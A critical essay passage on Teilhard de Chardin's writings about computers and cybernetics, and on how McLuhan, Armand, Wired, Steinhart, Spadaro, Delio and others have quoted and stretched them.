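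The equations are sound, but they do not support Teilhard's theory. The missing information is what the observer does not know about the system, and it does not indicate whether the system has an inner life. A perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost no entropy, yet nobody would call it more conscious than a mouse. The equations therefore do not supply the quantity Teilhard needed, one that rises with consciousness. Wiener had also ruled out treating information as a second kind of energy in the book Teilhard read, where he wrote, "Information is information, not matter or energy."

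Teilhard mentions cybernetics again in a 1953 essay about the cyclotron at Berkeley, a machine that accelerates atomic particles. In Ebacher's account, Teilhard stood beside it and felt a second whirlwind around the electromagnetic one, this one of human beings drawn in from every side. He then thought of electron microscopes, giant telescopes, interplanetary rockets and the marvels of cybernetics, and saw the same thing happening around each of them, as the task captured the people working on it, bound them together and changed them. This fits the "thinking machine" of 1947, because his attention was on the researchers around the apparatus.

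### What Teilhard feared

Teilhard had fears about technology. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he compared humanity to the sorcerer's apprentice, who in Goethe's ballad enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He wrote that inventing had begun as a kind of game but had become deadly serious, and that the apprentice now had hold of forces so powerful that he was beginning to fear causing a disaster in nature. Teilhard was worried about the apprentice's character, whereas the trouble in the ballad comes from the broom.

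He therefore asked for moral progress to match technical progress. He argued that whatever people build will crumble if they have no conscience, and that the more power they gain over living matter, the more careful they must be not to violate other minds. He added that lying, a fairly minor evil in small groups, was becoming a major vice in large societies. For these reasons, he considered ethics literally "a condition of survival for the human race". He then claimed that above a certain level technical progress "necessarily and functionally adds moral progress to itself". This does not follow, because needing something to survive does not guarantee that people will have it.

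His second fear was of organization without spirit. In the January 1947 talk, he attributed to Marxism the belief that organization is everything, and objected that "maximum organization is not a direction". He said that entrusting the whole human problem to organization would end in death, because complex arrangements are unstable and can break down. For him, the final test of technology was whether people kept their zest for action. Ebacher connects this with Teilhard's view that the perfect routines of bees, ants and termites were a trap for consciousness. Ebacher also cites a 1948 text in which Teilhard corrected the suggestion that outside pressure alone could unite humanity. These warnings are in tension with his calm about unemployment, because if progress can end in insect-like routine, the energy that machines release may not go towards thought.

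The fear Teilhard repeated most was that people would lose their taste for going on. In *The Human Rebound* he warned that humanity's drive could wither amid mountains of coal, oceans of petroleum and limitless stocks of corn. By 1949 he had added uranium to the list, in a passage that Ebacher quotes. In the 1951 essay he wrote that the man of tomorrow would "lie down and sleep" on his heaps of wheat and iron if he stopped wanting anything beyond his present state. Teilhard had noticed that people who can reflect on their work can also decide that it is pointless, a possibility that forecasts based on resources leave out. But he did not apply this thought to the unemployed, whom he counted as freed brains, although the unemployed in Marienthal had stopped borrowing books.

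In these essays, Teilhard never considered a machine that acts against people. He came closest when he wrote of a machine "working to defeat their purpose", but he was describing how economists saw the economy, and he thought they were wrong to be alarmed. In another passage from 1947, which Ebacher quotes, he told his readers to be reassured, because the vast industrial and social system around them was not trying to crush them or take away their souls.

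Wiener did consider the possibility in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he discussed Dubarle's 1948 article on the governing machine. He replied that such a device was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he saw a danger that a few people would use it to control everyone else. He also warned that a machine able to learn might not make the decisions its makers would have made, or even decisions they could accept. Control by a few bears directly on Teilhard's main subject, because a small group with such a machine might unify the planet without the sympathy he thought true union required.

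## How later writers have quoted and read the passages

### Marshall McLuhan and the electronic brain

McLuhan, Teilhard's best-known reader on technology, began with radio. *The Phenomenon of Man* calls the discovery of electromagnetic waves a biological event, and McLuhan (1961) wrote of this passage that Teilhard, whatever the weaknesses of his work, had "correctly defined the major change of our age".

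McLuhan quoted that passage at length in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), where he called Teilhard a very romantic biologist. Serra, in *Uma leitura da "sociedade da comunicação" a partir de Teillard de Chardin*, sets the quotation beside McLuhan's commentary. McLuhan wrote that electricity had moved the human senses outside the body, creating what Teilhard called the noosphere, which McLuhan explained as a technological brain. The world, he wrote, had become "a computer, an electronic brain" rather than a huge library like Alexandria's.

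McLuhan introduced the computer himself, since Teilhard's passage mentions only the railway, the car, the aeroplane and radio waves. He also described a noosphere made of machines, which Teilhard had treated as the equipment of the thinking people who make it up. McLuhan did not share Teilhard's confidence. He added that as our senses go outside us, "Big Brother goes inside", and he expected a small world full of panic.

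In another passage that McLuhan quoted, Teilhard asked how a vertebrate that spreads its limbs differs from an airman gliding on wings he has added to himself. Serra traces McLuhan's later thesis that media are extensions of the human body to such passages. This influence is plausible, but in 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp had already described tools as projections of the body's organs, so McLuhan could have found the idea elsewhere.

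### Louis Armand and the French quarrel over cybernetics

Teilhard's admirers in France included senior engineers and officials. One was Louis Armand, who had run the national railways and then Euratom, the European atomic energy body. He sat on one of the two honorary committees that sponsored *L'Avenir de l'homme* when it came out in 1959. *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970* (Moatti, 2017) describes how Armand used Teilhard's ideas over the next decade.

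In 1968 Armand thanked Teilhard for a growth of faith in the future, and took the worldwide spread of Teilhard's thought as proof that planetization had begun. He took the term and the optimism from Teilhard and added the cybernetics himself. He hoped that feedback would let trains guide themselves, and that computers would relieve the anxious brains of railway staff, who would intervene only when something unexpected happened. This is close to Teilhard's view of what computers do for scientists.

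Armand then applied the idea to politics. In a 1961 book with Michel Drancourt, he wrote that organization and information would free politicians from useless and exhausting discussions, because their obligations followed from "véritables théorèmes" (real theorems). This view is closer to Dubarle's governing machine than to Teilhard, who had objected that organization alone gives no direction.

The Belgian writer Raoul Vaneigem belonged to the Situationists, a revolutionary group of artists and theorists. In 1967 he attacked Armand and three others as "chiens de garde du futur" (watchdogs of the future). He thought the cult of the future was as reactionary as the cult of the past. The same year, the philosopher Henri Lefebvre invented the "cybernanthrope", a human being who admires machines, distrusts strong emotions and runs his life by rules that technicians set.

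Moatti argues that Teilhard gave Armand's ideas about management the authority of science, and that his grand story also suited Christians in their contest with Marxism. This seems right, since Armand needed Teilhard's reputation more than anything Teilhard had written about machines. But Vaneigem's objection also applies to Teilhard where he called any attempt to slow mechanization impossible, because a forecast that rules out resistance favours whoever is already in charge.

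### *Wired*, Minsky and the Internet

In June 1995 Jennifer Cobb Kreisberg wrote in the American technology magazine *Wired* that Teilhard "saw the Net coming" more than half a century before it arrived. According to Serra, she also traced his influence on Al Gore, then US vice-president, and on John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. In a 1997 interview quoted in Shafer's *From Noosphere to Theosphere* (2002), Barlow credited Teilhard "probably more than any other single writer" with setting his course, and thought that the Internet was wiring together the collective mind Teilhard had described.

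Barlow's statement is good evidence that Teilhard influenced people who shaped opinion about the Internet, but it does not show that Teilhard predicted the Internet. Kreisberg also overstates the interval. Her half-century ends in 1995, when the public was discovering the Internet, but engineers had connected the first computers of its forerunner, the ARPANET, in 1969. That was about thirty years after Teilhard drafted *The Phenomenon of Man* and twenty-two years after he wrote his sentence on computers.

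*Minsky et Teilhard ou l’esprit de la société* (Provençal, 1996), from Quebec, compares Teilhard with Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) explains a mind as a society of very simple processes he called agents. Provençal reversed this idea, describing a society that has a mind, with people as its agents.

Provençal worked out the parallel between a mind and a human community in some detail, although Minsky had said that he did not want to suggest any such resemblance. In Minsky's theory, memory relies on "K-lines", connections that attach to whichever agents are active when a person has an idea and can switch them on again later. Provençal compared K-lines to written texts, with newspapers and journals as society's short-term memory and books as its long-term memory. He also compared the way the brain spreads one function over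 several places to every region having its own schools and hospitals.

Provençal took from Teilhard the idea that science is a collective act of perception, but did not quote him on computers. He used Minsky to dispute Teilhard's view that a social mind is inevitable. He argued that a brain organizes its thoughts without a master programme, so a social mind need not follow a single compulsory path, and that no law of physics, biology or culture guarantees that such a mind will appear.

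His conclusion is sound, but the analogy does little to support it, because a writer can draw almost any politics from the brain by choosing which facts about it to count. He praised the society of neurons as free and peaceful because neurons do not kill one another to survive, but he had earlier quoted Minsky on the "predators" in an embryo's brain that are programmed to find and kill misplaced cells.

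The American journalist Tom Wolfe wrote in 2000 that half a century earlier "only Teilhard foresaw" the Internet. But Wolfe mocked the belief that the human mind expands as the network spreads, calling it "digibabble". He also claimed that McLuhan, a devout Catholic convert, never mentioned Teilhard because the Church had declared Teilhard's work unorthodox. Shafer corrected him by pointing to three references to Teilhard and two long quotations from him in McLuhan's *The Gutenberg Galaxy*.

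Wolfe's claim also fails on its main point. Even Vidal, who thinks Teilhard came very close to formulating something like the birth of the Internet, finds that he never joined networks to computers. Inventing the Internet meant joining the two, which required people to see that a computer could send, store and fetch messages as well as calculate.

Teilhard foresaw that electrical communication would bind humanity together and change how it thinks, but several of his contemporaries expected the same. Vidal lists two earlier writers, Paul Otlet in 1935 and H. G. Wells, with his "world brain", in 1938. Otlet, a Belgian bibliographer, imagined a reader at a desk with a screen and a telephone, consulting documents held in a distant building, which is closer to the Web than anything in Teilhard.

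The French sociologist Philippe Breton complained in *Le culte de l'Internet* (2000) that the network's admirers had adopted Teilhard's vision but left out God. He traced the phrase "collective intelligence", which the philosopher Pierre Lévy had popularized, to *The Phenomenon of Man*. In the passage that Serra quotes, Teilhard used the phrase for what humanity stores up through tradition, and went on to discuss teaching and education, not machines.

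Serra also finds the Internet readings partial and even distorted, because Teilhard treated planetization as part of a modern crisis. In Teilhard's account, peoples pressed together stay hostile or closed to one another until they learn a new kind of love. But Serra admits that the admirers' readings have some basis, since Teilhard's scientific side encouraged them.

Shafer's own essay is admiring. She calls cyberspace a "global agora", or public square, and hopes it will help religions and cultures talk to one another, though she mentions that it also carries racist propaganda. For Teilhard's view of computers she relies mainly on his 1949 passage on cybernetics, which she shortens. She cuts his comparison with what optics had done for sight, which made clear that the machines were aids to a human brain. She then uses her own words, "leading to", to connect the machines directly to "auto-cerebralisation",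 the brain's further development of itself.

She also quotes the English version of Teilhard's 1953 essay on the cyclotron, which includes "Computers" in a list of great machines. According to Ebacher, the French refers at that point to the marvels of cybernetics. English readers therefore see Teilhard mention computers slightly more often than he did.

### From the Omega Point to the Singularity

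Erik Davis, an American writer on religion and technology, reworked a section of his book *TechGnosis* (1998) for an art magazine as *The Omega Network* (2008). He quotes Teilhard on the "insidious growth" of computers but calls them "astounding" where the English translation has "astonishing", and he dates the remark to the early 1950s. It appeared in January 1947. The wrong date matters more than the wrong adjective, because by the early 1950s companies were selling computers and Wiener's *Cybernetics* was famous. The later date makes Teilhard's remark seem less early than it was and suggests he knew more about the field than he did at the time.

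Davis thought that the Omega Point "clearly foreshadows" the Singularity, the moment when technical change outruns anyone's ability to predict it. He noticed that both resemble older religious accounts of the end of history. He was also uneasy about the communion of minds that Teilhard welcomed, writing that to someone living under surveillance it may look like the end of privacy and feel like "an identity crisis". To protect a person inside such a network, he suggested laws and institutions together with a strong idea of the self. Teilhard held that true union makes people more distinct, but he meant union through love, and a network can connect people without it.

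Later in 2008 the philosopher Eric Steinhart made the most detailed case for Teilhard as a prophet of the Singularity. Steinhart wrote for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and he was open about translating Teilhard charitably into the language of computing.

He began with the law of complexity-consciousness and measured complexity by logical depth, a concept devised by the physicist Charles Bennett. Logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A crystal is shallow because a short program can generate its repeating pattern quickly. A string of random digits is also shallow, since the program can do little but copy it out. A living thing is deep because only a long process could have produced it. This measure improves on Teilhard's, which could judge an animal's complexity only by its nervous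 system, but nobody knows how to calculate the logical depth of an animal such as a mouse.

Steinhart then replaced consciousness with computation, because he thought it obsolete to attribute any degree of mind to cells and molecules. In his version of the law, more complex systems appear together with more powerful computers. He defined computer X as more powerful than computer Y if X can simulate Y but Y cannot simulate X. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that one universal machine can simulate every other, so with enough time and memory all general-purpose computers are equally powerful by this definition. A greater difficulty is that Teilhard wanted to explain why matter has an inner life, and the new law does not address this, since a machine can compute whether or not it has one.

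Steinhart arranged Teilhard's history of the universe under the six epochs that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil set out in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

| Kurzweil's epoch | What Steinhart takes from Teilhard | What Steinhart changes or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and chemistry | Stars build heavier atoms out of hydrogen | Removes the trace of mind in particles |
| Biology | Molecules combine into cells and cells into animals | Finds computation in networks of molecules |
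| Brains | Thought turns back on itself | Treats a self-conscious being as a computer that programs itself |
| Technology | Machines, radio, computers and control of heredity | Makes the super-Brain the sum of all computing and communications technology |
| Merger of humans and technology | A single thinking envelope around the Earth | Covers the Earth with tiny computing robots that run copies of living things |
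| The universe wakes up | Humanity leaves matter and joins Omega | Runs human "body-programs" in a physical but non-material network |

The match is looser than this arrangement suggests. Steinhart lists the epochs Teilhard himself recognized as stars, planets, life and intelligence, with no separate epoch for technology.

Steinhart also omits parts of the computer passage when he quotes it, including Teilhard's aside on telepathy and the phrase "the insidious growth of", which English readers might take as a warning. He ends the quotation before "and in the realm of thought", so his super-Brain masters only a "supersphere in the universe" and sounds more like Kurzweil's.

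Steinhart applies Teilhard's phrase "geometrical progression" to information technology and sees in it a primitive form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. In the passage as Serra quotes it, however, the phrase describes the growth of economic and cultural ties. Teilhard illustrated these ties with the modern person's daily ration of iron, cotton, electricity, cinema and foreign news.

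Steinhart's better evidence is the statement in the 1947 essay that machines accelerate and multiply their own growth. He reads this as describing a global machine that directs its own evolution. But in the next sentence, which he leaves out, Teilhard identifies the "inventive core" of the apparatus with the thinking centre of the noosphere. In 1947 that centre was human, and the essay never describes a machine designing a better machine by itself.

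These passages offer too little evidence to call Teilhard "almost surely the first" to discuss acceleration towards a Singularity. He expected human intelligence to rise to a higher level and thought technical progress was speeding up. But in a 1909 essay, the American historian Henry Adams had already calculated that the acceleration of thought might bring it to its limit by 1921.

Steinhart concedes that the period of rapid technical change is not what he calls Teilhard's Singularity. The Singularity comes later, and Teilhard identified it with the Parousia, Christ's return at the end of time. Steinhart thus uses "Singularity" for two different events, and the claim of priority concerns the one that interested Teilhard less.

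Kurzweil and Teilhard also differ widely on timescale. In 2005, Kurzweil expected the Singularity in 2045. In his 1951 essay on the ultra-human, which Moatti quotes, Teilhard saw humanity's next state stretching ahead over hundreds of thousands of years "ou plus probablement sur des millions" (or more probably over millions). Steinhart can point to another remark, that humanity seemed to be approaching a critical point in Teilhard's own time, but that remark was about social organization.

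Teilhard's last stage is also spiritual. He regarded settling other planets as a dead end. In the final sentence of the 1951 essay, he wrote of a passage "by translation or dematerialization" to another sphere of the universe. Kurzweil, by contrast, expects intelligence to spread outwards and turn ordinary matter into computers.

Steinhart tries to reconcile them through the pleroma, a New Testament word for fullness that Teilhard used for the completed union of the world with Christ. He suggests that beneath matter lies a network of infinitely powerful computers. Each computer takes half as long for each step as for the previous one, so it finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time. The dead would live again as programs in this network, each running all the others inside itself. The scheme is ingenious, but there is no evidence that such machines exist, and Teilhard did not imagine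 the union in this way. According to Serra, Teilhard distinguished a person's works, which others can take over, from the self, which cannot be handed on without being lost. By that distinction, a program belongs with the works, because others can take it over.

Moatti advises caution with Steinhart's article because of Steinhart's declared ties to both religion and transhumanism. Those ties do not make the article wrong, and Steinhart is candid about weak points. He rejects the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that a universe in which intelligence never dies out is probable because the idea is beautiful. His account of influence is also convincing. In 1986 Tipler and John Barrow refined the Omega Point as an infinitely powerful computer at the end of a collapsing universe. The roboticist Hans Moravec and others took up their ideas, often without knowing where the ideas came from. Astronomers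 have since found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which is evidence against such a collapse.

Popular articles often cut Teilhard's text much more heavily. One article on the Christian Transhumanist Association's website credits him with anticipating the Internet, based on fragments from *The Phenomenon of Man* joined by ellipses, including "network of links", "a nervous system" and "over the whole earth". A reader who sees only these words will naturally think of the Internet, because the ellipses omit whatever else Teilhard was discussing.

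### Catholic readings, from the Web to AI

The Italian Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, then editor of the review *La Civiltà Cattolica*, used the 1947 passage in *Cyberteologia* (2012), a book on Christian thought in the age of the Internet. Giustozzi summarizes and criticizes his reading in *Per una normalizzazione dell’ermeneutica degli scritti teilhardiani*. In Spadaro's quotation, the computers are "macchine calcolatrici" (calculating machines), which is probably closer to Teilhard's French than the English is. In Giustozzi's summary, however, these machines start a revolution that will transform the organization of human life, whereas Teilhard had predicted only a revolution in research.

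Spadaro preferred Teilhard to Lévy, whose idea of collective intelligence seemed to him to reduce each person to a terminal. He thought Teilhard kept the individual whole, because Teilhard held that union differentiates people, and kept the network open to God. Breton had shown how much Lévy took from Teilhard, so Spadaro was in effect restoring the parts of Teilhard's thought that Lévy had left out.

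Giustozzi objects that Spadaro's reading makes the noosphere too tame. Spadaro discusses communication, but Teilhard also expected physics and biology to remake nature and human beings through control of atoms, enzymes and hormones. Giustozzi therefore calls Teilhard a thinker of technology. This recovers a side of Teilhard that discussions of the Internet tend to overlook, and it corrects an overemphasis on computers, which he saw as one research instrument among several.

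Since 2025 the subject has shifted from the Internet to AI. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) is about the human person in the age of AI. The Franciscan sister and theologian Ilia Delio had already argued in *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020) that AI continues the evolution of mind that Teilhard described. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026), she reduces the Pope's account of what it now means to be human to one word, "remain", and finds it too small for the moment and for the Church's own tradition. Teilhard supports her in one respect, since he called humanity still embryonic in 1951. But he expected it to mature through union among people, so citing him does not settle whether AI is part of that growth.

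In *The Second Fire*, an October essay on AI, Delio (2026) begins by recalling a moment at the edge of the ocean when she felt God shining through the water and the sand. She says this helped her understand Teilhard's sense of a divine presence in all matter, and she traces his lifelong search for it to a piece of iron that drew him as a child. She stresses that he saw matter as raised up on the way to spirit, not left behind. Steinhart, reading the line on "dematerialization", had concluded that intelligence would finally cease to be material. Teilhard expressed both views within about a year, and neither passage concerns thinking machines.
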